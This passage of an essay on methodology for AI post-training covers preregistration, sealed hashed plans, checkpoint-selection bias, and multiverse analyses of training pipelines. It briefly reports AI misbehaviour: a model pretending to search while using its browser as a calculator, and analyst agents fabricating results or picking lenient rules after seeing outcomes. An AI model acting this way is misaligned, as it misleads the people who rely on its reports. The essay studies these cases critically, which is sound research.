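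A developer that prefers broad principles can recover some of that advantage by publishing worked cases with its reasons, including cases where two principles conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have answers that several principles already support, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the decision is difficult. He also objects that OpenAI removed sections asking models to love humanity and be curious while describing the deletions as retiring style guidance. OpenAI could measure whether those deletions change any answers to contested questions by training one version of a model with the old sections and one without.

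## Preregistering a post-training run

If OpenAI trained one model with the deleted sections and one without, its staff would still have to decide which questions to ask both models and how big a difference would count as an effect. Staff who made those decisions after reading the answers could find support for either conclusion. Preregistration guards against this by recording the decisions, with a date, before anyone has seen the results.

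### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Trials with statistically significant results are more likely to appear in medical journals, which makes treatments look better than they are. According to *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, journal editors responded in 2005 by making registration a condition of publication. A 2007 US law required many trials to post their results in a public registry within a year of completion. Readers can notice if a registered trial's results never appear or if its authors switch to a different outcome.

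*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit. Null results were more common in the later trials. Registration may have contributed, but so may better standard care, which would leave less for a new drug to improve.

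Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration called the Registered Report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data. The researchers can later make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

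Researchers chose which format to use, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Someone who doubts a famous finding, for example, has more reason to want guaranteed publication than someone who expects a clear positive result. The format that guarantees publication also fixes the plan in advance, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The evidence for preregistration without that promise is weaker. In 193 psychology studies preregistered this way, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. Vaccaro cites this comparison as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the comparison found no significant difference in effect size or in the share of null results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with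 116.

*Study preregistration* found significant results for 16% of preregistered hypotheses in parapsychology and 47% of those that weren't preregistered. The effects this field studies probably don't exist, and if they don't, a preference for harder hypotheses can't explain the gap. Flexible analysis and selective publication are more likely causes.

A plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the final report. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* made that comparison for 459 preregistered studies. About half of the articles left out at least one planned hypothesis, and 18% of the studies reported a hypothesis in a different direction than planned.

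### Claims and products

Developers make claims about their models, such as "this model is even-handed" or "the update reduced political lean". Although a model itself isn't true or false, hidden choices can make these claims false, just as they can make a psychologist's published claim false. Preregistration can constrain developers' claims much as it constrains claims in psychology.

Preregistration can't show that the developer chose the right values. Suppose one company registers a plan for a model that argues for and against more immigration equally often, and another registers a plan for one that defends open borders in 90% of its answers. Both companies run their tests as planned, and both models pass. The results show that each company built what it intended, but they give no reason to prefer one target over the other.

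Even the first target is a value judgment. Few people would want a model to argue equally often for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, and people disagree about which other questions should be exempt from equal treatment. A public plan at least lets critics object to the target before the company has a finished model to defend.

The two example claims also need different evidence. To support "This model is even-handed," the developer only has to test that one model thoroughly. "The update reduced political lean" is a claim about a recipe, so the developer has to train with both the old and new recipes, using several seeds for each.

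### A form for one update

Suppose a developer's current model takes the left-wing side in 70% of the answers in which it takes any side on policy. The team plans to add new example answers to bring this share down to 60% or less. Its preregistration might look like this:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | On contested policy questions, the model explains the main positions. If it takes a side, it doesn't systematically favour the left or the right. A list of topics is attached. |
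| Main measure | The left-wing share of answers that take a side, on 1,000 unused questions with one answer each. The judge model's version and full prompt are attached. |
| Other measures | Refusals, counted separately from balanced answers, and success in arguing for either side on request. |
| Acceptance thresholds | A left-wing share of 40% to 60%; a rise in refusals of at most two percentage points; success on at least 95% of requests to argue a side. |
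| If a threshold is missed | The company doesn't call the model even-handed, and the release lead explains in writing any decision to release it. |
| Runs and seeds | Three runs of the old recipe and three of the new one, with all six seeds listed. The first new run is the release candidate. |
| Choice of checkpoint | The best of 20 on a separate set of practice questions. Nobody opens the test questions until this choice is final. |
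| Who may deviate | The training lead may change data and settings until the test questions are opened. After that, nobody may change a measure or threshold. |
| Deviation log | The date, the change, the reason, the person responsible, and which results that person had already seen. |

The other measures are needed because a model could pass the main one in ways users wouldn't like. If it refused almost every political question, its few answers might still be evenly split. It might also have lost the ability to argue for a side when asked, as happened to the models Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided data.

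The expected seed noise determines how many runs the team needs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3.3 percentage points, the median that Liu and colleagues found for a similar score, three runs per recipe give the team a better than 90% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. The averages would have to differ by about 5.3 points to pass the conventional significance threshold. If the release candidate scores 60% but the three new runs average only four points below the old ones, the company can say that the model met its target, but not yet that the new examples were the reason.

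### The best of twenty checkpoints

To see why the form keeps the practice questions separate from the test questions, suppose the team used the test questions to choose among its 20 checkpoints and then reported the score of the one it chose. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true left-wing share of 62%, which misses the target.

If about 600 of the 1,000 answers take a side, chance gives each measured share a standard error of about two points. One checkpoint would then score 60% or less only 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

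$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 0.97$$

The lowest of the 20 scores would average 58.3%, which is 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The company would release a failing model to users and announce that it had passed comfortably.

In practice the errors are not independent, because the checkpoints are similar and answer the same questions. If the checkpoints share half of the error variance, the expected lowest score rises to 59.4%, which still passes.

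A team can reasonably choose the best checkpoint, since one may really lean less than the others, but reporting the score that decided the choice is a mistake. On new questions, the chosen checkpoint would average 62% and pass only 16% of the time, while any real improvement would still show. Trying several judge prompts and reporting the most favorable result creates the same problem.

### Registering tests of finished models

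Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents goes into more detail about testing. Researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the judge's prompt and the rule for handling refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a plan could otherwise describe the final test accurately but leave out, say, 15 earlier prompt wordings. The template lets researchers make decisions in stages if the plan states the rule, such as making the task easier if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%.

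To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

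An economist objected that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to keep searching until something works. In post-training, too, testing the finished model is the cheap step, so that is where a preregistered plan can prevent the most searching of this kind.

Preregistration normally relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone can keep testing a released model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes that researchers finalize their procedure using current models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model that a company releases.

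They tried this with 11 prompting set-ups and 20 models on two tasks where they knew the correct result. In the first, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the second, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of daily food diaries. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. A set-up counted as producing a false finding if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

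| Task | False findings | Not repeated on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later and repeated only one of the previous model's seven false findings. Waiting for a new model causes little delay, since the median wait over the period they studied was about ten days.

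The food diary result is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs and no real effect, chance alone produces a score of 53% or more about 31% of the time. A lucky finding would therefore disappear on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. On this task, the protocol may mostly have removed lucky findings by measuring again, as a fresh set of test questions would. The experiment provides less evidence about whether a prompt that exploits one model's quirks also works on another.

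A developer can't use the protocol unchanged, because the developer controls the next model and could train it on material that resembles the test. The people who write the test would have to keep its questions from the people who train the model. Outside researchers don't control the model's training, so they could register a test of political leaning today and apply it to whichever model a company releases next.

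### Exploration and changing plans

A post-training team rarely knows at the start which data mixture will work, and a plan that fixed the mixture would prevent it from finding a better one. Developers may therefore object to preregistration. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* addresses a similar problem by dividing the preregistration form in two. Before training, researchers record the problem, the data and the measures of success. After training, but before they open the test data, they record the method they settled on. A post-training team could likewise try any mixture it wanted, as long as it froze the model before opening the test questions.

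Committing to a plan early doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

Plans also change from day to day. Marin, an open project that builds language models in public, says it trained a 32-billion-parameter model by starting the run, monitoring it closely and making changes along the way. The team had to intervene when the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and a plan that forbade this would have wasted the run. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, accept that sticking to a plan isn't always possible or even desirable, but readers need to know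 when researchers depart from it.

Whether a change makes the test unfair depends mostly on what the person making it already knew. A test of political lean is still fair if an engineer lowers the learning rate because the loss has become unstable, but not if someone drops immigration from the list of topics after seeing a bad score on it, even if the stated reason sounds sensible. The log in the form therefore records which results the person had seen. Routine changes need only a line each, and a team could generate most of these lines automatically from its version history.

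### Sealed plans

A company can make much of the form public while revealing very little about its methods to competitors. For example, a rival gains almost nothing from knowing that refusals may rise by two points. The data and training settings are more sensitive, and for these a company can publish a sealed commitment.

A company can commit to a plan before revealing it by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash. The company publishes the hash now and the plan later, and anyone can then check that the two match. If the plan follows a public template, an outsider might discover an undisclosed threshold by hashing the template with every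 likely value, so the company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

The hash can also determine the random seeds. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of models that classify conflicts between Chinese laws, registered its plan on a public site before taking any planned measurements. It fixed the number of runs at 18 and derived the seeds from the plan's hash, so the researchers couldn't choose seeds that happened to work well. A developer could generate the form's six seeds the same way. Someone could still get new seeds by editing a comma in the plan, but would have to train the models to find out whether those seeds were better.

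A hash of a plan does not show when the plan was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports the time, to the second, when its authors froze their plan, but acknowledges that only their private repository records it. Readers can check that a copy of the plan matches the hash, but they have to trust the authors about the date. Posting the hash on an independent registry would give readers independent evidence of the date.

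Even an independent date shows only that the plan existed by then. The company might already have run the test. It might also have sealed 20 plans with different thresholds, intending to open whichever one the model passed. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that another registry, OSF, makes every plan public after an embargo. A string of characters on a company's own website has neither safeguard. The company should number its commitments and announce an opening date for each, so that outsiders can tell if one stays closed.

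The seal also doesn't prove that the team followed the plan, which somebody would have to check against training logs. And while the plan is sealed, critics can't point out a poor measure in time for the team to replace it. A company could reduce this problem by showing the plan to a few outside reviewers in confidence.

### What developers have preregistered

OpenAI has come closest to preregistering how a commercial model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as lying about its tools or producing hateful content. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures.

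The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The worst error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which happened 21 times as often as predicted.

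The team also hypothesised that its forecasts would beat estimates based on OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. The difference was significant at first (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, the team found and fixed a coding error that had made those estimates too weak. The p-value rose to 0.047, and the team no longer calls the result confirmatory.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter public summary, reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 and emphasises behaviours whose frequency changed a lot, where the method did better. It doesn't mention that the main hypothesis was unsupported. Readers can see from the registered plan that the main test covered all 20 behaviours.

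Marin goes further in making preregistration routine. Contributors must describe each training experiment in a public post that includes a prediction or goal, which, according to the project's guidelines, "serves as a preregistration". In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), Percy Liang reports that the team preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model's loss was slightly lower. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how it answers contested questions.

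No developer appears to have publicly preregistered a value outcome, such as political lean, for a post-training run. None of OpenAI's 20 categories measures which side a model takes on a contested issue. But OpenAI says its method can be applied to any property of a deployed model, so forecasting how often the next model will take a side on immigration might require little more than a new grading prompt.

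## Comparing many pipeline versions: multiverse analysis and specification curves

A preregistered plan usually tests one combination of choices. If a developer registers a run that uses DPO and an apology filter, readers learn how the resulting model answers political questions, but not whether a model trained with PPO and no filter would answer differently. In a multiverse analysis, the developer runs many reasonable combinations and reports every result, so readers can compare them.

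*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single analysis can hide how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. Twenty-nine teams used the same data on 146,028 pairs of soccer players and referees to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 11% lower than those of light-skinned players to nearly three times as high. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of each analysis explained little of the variation in estimates.

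### From a list of options to a curve

Few projects can recruit 29 teams, so one team can instead list the choices that those teams might have made. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 by doing this for a study of religion and the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious at their most fertile time, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012 in the first of two samples).

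The reanalysis listed five decisions about preparing the data, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. These gave 180 combinations for the first sample, but 60 were inconsistent because they measured cycle length one way to estimate fertility and another way to decide whom to exclude. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave a significant result. For social attitudes in the second sample, the result depended mostly on the definition of "single". It was nearly always significant when dating women counted as single, and never when they counted as in a relationship. A clearer survey question about relationship status would have removed much of this doubt.

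Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a chart and a statistical test. Together, the two papers give this procedure:

1. List the decisions and the defensible options for each.
2. Combine the options in every possible way, and drop combinations that are invalid or redundant.
3. Run all the remaining combinations, or a random sample if there are too many.
4. Sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve.
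5. Beneath each point, mark the choices that produced it.
6. Test whether the curve as a whole differs from what chance would produce.

Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification curve analysis to a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, with estimates ranging from one death fewer to 12 more for feminine names. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant in that direction. If names had no effect, chance would produce about 43 (2.5%). The choices plotted beneath the curve showed that only an unusual combination gave a negative estimate, so critics could not fairly claim that masculine names were deadlier.

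### Multiverses of models

In the two psychology examples, each combination is a new analysis of old data and takes seconds. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to cases where each combination requires training a new model. Its first case study concerned two optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes in its parameters. An earlier paper had claimed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beats the popular optimiser Adam, but two replications had found that this advantage disappears if Adam's epsilon, a setting most people ignore, is also adjusted.

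Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with SGD and with Adam at many combinations of learning rate and epsilon. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam did better at low ones. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimisers, and epsilon for almost none. A team that compared them at a single learning rate could honestly have concluded that either was better. Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO may also depend on the learning rate, because they gave DPO one 20 times as high. Running both methods at several learning rates would show how much of DPO's larger effect on stances comes from the method.

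The second case study examined whether training on larger batches of examples makes a model less accurate on new images. Accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, so the effect of each setting depended on the other. The formal evidence for this interaction was weak, since the data favoured a statistical model with the interaction over one without it by only 1.7 to 1. The pattern in the plots is more persuasive because it appeared for three types of model on two data sets, but it covers only the 100 of 224 runs that fitted their training data almost perfectly.

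Bell and colleagues also found that searching for the most accurate settings led to one good region, while exploring all the settings revealed a long plateau with nearly equal accuracy. Outcomes for two groups could differ along that plateau. The group labels were random and invented, so this only illustrates the idea, but the idea matters for post-training. When several versions of a model score equally well on benchmarks, a developer who has measured how each answers contested questions can use those answers to choose between them.

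Crainic, Yee and Koh varied the questions instead of the training in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents. They changed the model, the persona it adopts, the wording of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature (how random the answers are) and the number of example answers in the prompt. These choices made 2,592 combinations across six models, and the results cover 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey.

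The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. The size of the difference was less reliable, since on well-posed questions the gap between the simulated parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap between real voters. On gun control, question wording explained 16% of the variation in responses and the choice of model explained 6.5%, while on the other two questions the model mattered most. A developer who compares pipeline versions using one wording may therefore find a difference that would be smaller with another. Asking each finished model the same question in several ways takes little compute, so wording is worth including in the multiverse even when the training budget is small.

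Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a complete post-training pipeline. Ali and colleagues came close to doing this for one part of the pipeline, but they mostly varied the choices about raters and scales one at a time, so their results can't show how those choices combine.

### Sixty-four versions of one pipeline

The data in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how six choices affect the neutral share of a model's answers on immigration. The choices are:

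- whether a newer model writes the example answers, or an older one that often refuses;
- whether a filter removes apologetic answers;
- whether to use PPO or DPO;
- whether grading models see one random principle or the whole charter;
- whether to take a majority vote of the graders or keep all their ratings;
- whether the two answers in a pair must have similar lengths.

Six two-way choices give $2^6 = 64$ versions, and training each with three seeds takes 192 runs. Every combination is possible here, but some would not be if the list included SimPO and a choice of reference model, because SimPO doesn't use one.

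The developer averages the three runs of each version and sorts the 64 averages, which rise from 38% to 72%. The table shows every ninth version on the curve, with its choices listed beneath. The averages are invented and contain no leftover noise, so the arithmetic is easy to check.

| Position on the curve | 1 | 10 | 19 | 28 | 37 | 46 | 55 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral share (%)** | 38.0 | 42.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 51.4 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
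| Author of example answers | newer | newer | older | newer | older | older | older | older |
| Apology filter | on | on | on | off | on | on | off | off |
| Method | DPO | PPO | DPO | DPO | PPO | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| Principles shown to graders | one | one | one | all | one | all | one | all |
| Ratings | vote | all | vote | all | vote | all | vote | all |
| Similar lengths | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

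On the full curve, the 16 highest versions all combine the older author with no filter, and the 18 lowest all use the newer author. Both ways of handling the ratings appear throughout the curve, which suggests this choice matters little.

A main effect puts a number on such patterns. It is the average of the 32 versions with one option minus the average of the 32 with the other. Each average covers 96 runs, so if the standard deviation between seeds is again 3.3 points, the standard error is

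$$\text{SE} = 3.3\sqrt{\frac{2}{96}} \approx 0.48$$

| Change | Average before | Average after | Main effect | Effect divided by SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer author to older author | 45.0 | 59.0 | +14.0 | 29 |
| No filter to filter | 56.0 | 48.0 | −8.0 | 17 |
| One principle to whole charter | 49.0 | 55.0 | +6.0 | 13 |
| PPO to DPO | 54.0 | 50.0 | −4.0 | 8 |
| Any lengths to similar lengths | 51.3 | 52.7 | +1.4 | 2.9 |
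| Majority vote to all ratings | 51.7 | 52.3 | +0.6 | 1.3 |

The standard error is small because every run contributes to all six comparisons. It would have been 2.7 points if the developer had trained only two versions with three seeds each.

The filter's main effect of −8 is misleading, though, because the filter works very differently for the two authors:

| | No filter | Filter | Effect of the filter |
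|---|---|---|---|
| Newer author | 46 | 44 | −2 |
| Older author | 66 | 52 | −14 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, −12 points. Its standard error is 0.95, so noise is very unlikely to explain it. The likely cause in this example is that the filter deletes the older model's apologetic refusals, while the newer model seldom refuses.

If the developer had started with the newer author's answers and changed one choice at a time, with three seeds per version, the filter would have appeared to lower the neutral share by two points. That is well within the noise, so the developer would have logged the filter as harmless. If a colleague later switched to the older author's answers, the same filter would lower the share by 14 points, and nobody would have a reason to suspect it. The log entry should therefore include the filter's effect for each author.

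### A curve made of noise

Sorting any set of numbers from lowest to highest produces a rising curve, so to judge the slope, the developer needs to know what the curve would look like if none of the choices mattered.

Simonsohn and colleagues get this null distribution by shuffling data. In the hurricane study, they randomly reassign the names to the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They then rerun all 1,728 analyses and repeat the whole process many times. If the real curve is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

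A post-training multiverse has no single data set with a column of names to shuffle, because each version is a separately trained model. Runs that differ only in their seed can show what the results would look like under the null hypothesis, because if none of the six choices had any effect, all 192 runs would be reruns of one recipe under different seeds. With a standard deviation of 3.3 points between such runs, averages of three would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Sorting 64 of these averages would typically give a curve spanning about nine points, compared with 34 for the developer's curve.

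The developer can build null curves from the existing reruns. Subtracting each version's average from its three runs leaves 192 deviations due only to chance. These are slightly too small, because each average is calculated from the same runs it is subtracted from, so the developer enlarges them by 22%. The developer then divides them at random into 64 groups of three, averages each group and sorts the averages to get one null curve, which a computer can repeat to produce thousands.

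The developer could instead shuffle the version labels among the 192 scores. This is a valid test of whether any choice matters, but it can easily miss the small effects because the shuffled scores still contain the large differences between the two authors, which count as noise. In this example, an effect would have to exceed 2.8 points to be significant at the conventional threshold, compared with 0.9 points in the test that uses the seeds. The effect of similar lengths would be significant only in the test that uses the seeds.

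Even that result is doubtful. The six main effects and 15 two-way interactions make 21 tests, so about one would be significant by chance if no choice mattered. Dividing the 5% threshold by 21 raises the smallest significant effect from 0.9 points to about 1.45, just above the 1.4 points for similar lengths. This choice is best recorded as having an effect that is probably real but too small to matter much.

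The calculation also assumes that every version is equally noisy. The sixfold range in seed noise that Liu and colleagues found makes this doubtful, so the developer should check the spread separately under each option. If DPO runs vary much more than PPO runs, pooling them makes differences among the DPO versions look more certain than they are.

### Fewer and cheaper runs

Apertus's short charter stage takes two hours on 32 computing nodes, so 192 runs would occupy those nodes for 16 days. The choices in the example also affect longer stages.

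A half fraction needs only 32 of the 64 versions. The developer labels one option of each choice +1 and the other −1, multiplies the six labels of each version, and trains only the versions whose product is +1. Each option then appears in 16 versions, and each pair of options from different choices appears together in eight. With the invented data, this half gives exactly the same six main effects and interaction as all 64.

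The half fraction cannot separate some effects from each other. For example, it mixes the effect of the filter with any joint effect of the other five choices, and the interaction of author and filter with any joint effect of the other four. Such complicated effects are usually small, so the saving in runs is worth it. With three seeds per version, the half fraction takes 96 runs and the standard error rises from 0.48 to 0.67. With one seed, it takes 32 runs and the standard error is 1.17, still small enough to detect the four largest main effects, but researchers would have to estimate seed noise by rerunning one version a few times.

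Versions can also share their early stages. The author and the filter affect SFT, while the other four choices come later. The developer could therefore train the four SFT recipes with three seeds each and reuse each of the 12 models for 16 later runs. This saves 180 SFT runs but makes the SFT comparisons less certain, because one unlucky SFT seed affects 16 results. If all the seed noise came from SFT, the standard error for the author's effect would be 1.9 points, four times as large as before. Treating the 192 final models as independent runs would understate this uncertainty.

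Other savings depend on whether the results carry over to the full model:

| Saving | Evidence that results carry over | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | WildChat shifted Llama's stances almost equally at 3 and 8 billion parameters | The same DPO training against immigration moved Llama by 0.46 and Qwen by 0.16 |
| Shorter runs | The neutral share after WildChat was near its peak at the first checkpoint | In one-sided training, models lost the ability to argue the other side only later |
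| Adapters, which train a small set of added parameters | A study of cognitive biases found the same broad pattern in models that others had trained | The comparison did not involve political stances |

No experiment in the table compares the effects of a whole set of choices on a small model with the effects of the same set on a frontier model. A developer could partly check whether small-model results carry over by training the four combinations of author and filter at full size. If the filter again matters much more with the older author, the small-model results are probably a reasonable guide to which choices matter, though the effect sizes may still be wrong.

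Numerical settings such as beta have no natural list of options, so Bell and colleagues use a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the results of runs nobody has made. They start with runs at a few dozen well-spread settings and fit the surrogate to the results. They then run the settings expected to most reduce the surrogate's overall uncertainty, refit it, and repeat.

When even this would take too many resources, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a "mini-multiverse" of the most important combinations. It recommends preregistering the selection, because deciding which combinations are important gives researchers another chance to steer the result. It also recommends reporting combinations that crash or fail to converge, which publications usually leave out. In post-training, a team that drops unstable DPO runs without saying so could make DPO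 look more predictable than it is.

### Disputes over the options

Two careful teams can build different multiverses from the same data. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give an example from research on teenagers and digital technology. One team ran specification curves on three data sets and concluded that any link between technology use and well-being is small. Another team disagreed with some of the first team's choices, ran its own curves on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being.

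A longer list doesn't settle such disputes. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications that seemed to show that findings in political science are fragile. A critic objected that many specifications violated basic statistical assumptions or were otherwise unjustified. Without most of these, the results were more stable. Rohrer and colleagues report a similar criticism of the red card study, whose estimates vary much less among analyses that plausibly address the same question.

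Developers face the same problem, because they learn little about their real options from a pipeline version that no team would consider releasing. They can set a minimum score on ordinary quality tests and exclude versions that fall below it. Registering this minimum along with the option list prevents anyone from dropping a version because its political answers are embarrassing. Where people disagree about an option, developers can show the results with and without it.

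The options are also not equally plausible, but counting versions treats them as if they were. In the invented example, 16 of 64 versions, or 25%, have a neutral share of at least 60%. If the developer adds a third author that behaves just like the newer one, there are 96 versions. The figure then falls to 17% and the filter's main effect shrinks from −8 to −6, although none of the original models has changed. Neither 25% nor 17% is the probability that a developer would have ended up with such a model. Rohrer and colleagues use the term "illusion of probability" for the general mistake of taking the most frequent result to be the most likely one.

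Averages have the same weakness. The mean neutral share of the 64 versions is 52%, but users talk to one released model, not the mean. In psychology, an average at least has some connection to a true effect, but a pipeline has no true neutral share. Each version is a different model that the developer could have built, so the range from 38% to 72% shows how much the possible products differ. This strengthens the criticism of averages, but it also means that wide variation isn't a sign that the method has failed.

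The best reply is to report which choices lead to which results, and to give little weight to the overall average. *IPMAN*, by Linde and colleagues, makes this case and argues that the usual charts make it hard to do. A density plot shows only how often each result occurs, and a specification curve includes the choices but becomes hard to read with as few as 144 specifications. The paper proposes a decision tree cut back to its most important branches. For the invented data, the first branch would separate the two authors. With the newer author, the neutral share averages 45% and the filter barely matters. With the older author, a second branch separates runs without the filter, which average 66%, from runs with it, which average 52%. This small tree covers the main finding of 192 runs, and most readers could remember it.

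A developer can avoid much of the argument about plausibility by starting from the pipeline it used. If the developer would never return to the older author, the relevant effect of the filter is −2. For an outsider asking why the company's previous model refused so often, the relevant effect is −14. Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom helped introduce the method, still value it as a reminder that any analysis could have been different, but they advise against taking it too seriously as a way of reaching conclusions.

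### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now do much of the work of listing options, writing the code and running the analyses, which used to take a team months. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents carry out 4,946 analyses of three data sets, including the one on red cards. A separate auditing model rejected a third of them, for reasons such as made-up results. The approved analyses still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect.

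The agents' instructions had a large effect on their conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to search for specifications that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected more of the encouraged analyses, 57% compared with 21%, but the difference was present among the analyses it approved. Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect.

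*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that stating a belief in the hypothesis in the prompt barely changed two coding agents' estimates but reversed one agent's verdict. That agent wrote less explicit plans, so it could choose a lenient rule after seeing the results. In one run, it noted that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary and then used the more lenient one. A developer who has agents analyse a post-training multiverse should therefore set the rule for the verdict in advance and have an ordinary script apply it.

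Agents can also produce a specification curve as a by-product. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) collected 4,392 specifications that agents had tried while analysing survey data on immigration and welfare. The specifications differed in seven kinds of choice, and no single choice fully separated positive from negative results. The sign depended on combinations of choices, much as the filter's effect depends on the author in the invented example.

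*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) offers the most complete procedure. One agent reads a published paper, its data and its code, and lists the analysis options. A second rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen an estimate, and chooses the statistical test. A third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Separating these roles was useful because the fourth agent caught a placebo test contaminated by the real effect and an invalid procedure that another agent had labelled a randomisation test.

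They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, with 1,755 estimates in total. The share of specifications that kept both the direction and the significance of a published result ranged from 0% to 78%. Five of the papers claimed robustness that their own data did not support. The ten papers are not a random sample of the journal, so these figures are weak evidence of its general quality. The cost was $28 to $96 per paper.

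A post-training multiverse would not be nearly as cheap. Agents reduce labour, which is almost the whole expense of a regression, but a pipeline's expense is mostly computing power, and 192 runs need the same amount whoever writes the settings files. Agents are likely to help more with the first two steps, listing the options and removing the invalid ones, which a developer can do before paying for any training.

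Lists from AI agents still need additions from people. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same financial data. All 150 estimated trends with the same basic type of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Choices also varied by model: 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures for market efficiency, while every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. When agents saw the five top-rated reports, many switched to the measure those reports used, apparently by imitation. A developer should therefore collect lists from several models that can't see each other's work, and also ask the company's critics for lists.

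## Auditing the record from outside

The experiments described so far depend on a developer that wants to know how its choices affected the model. An outside auditor must also deal with developers that would rather not find out, or that know but won't disclose it. Suppose a model refuses to discuss immigration, and the auditor wants to know which decision caused this, who made it and why.

### What an auditor needs

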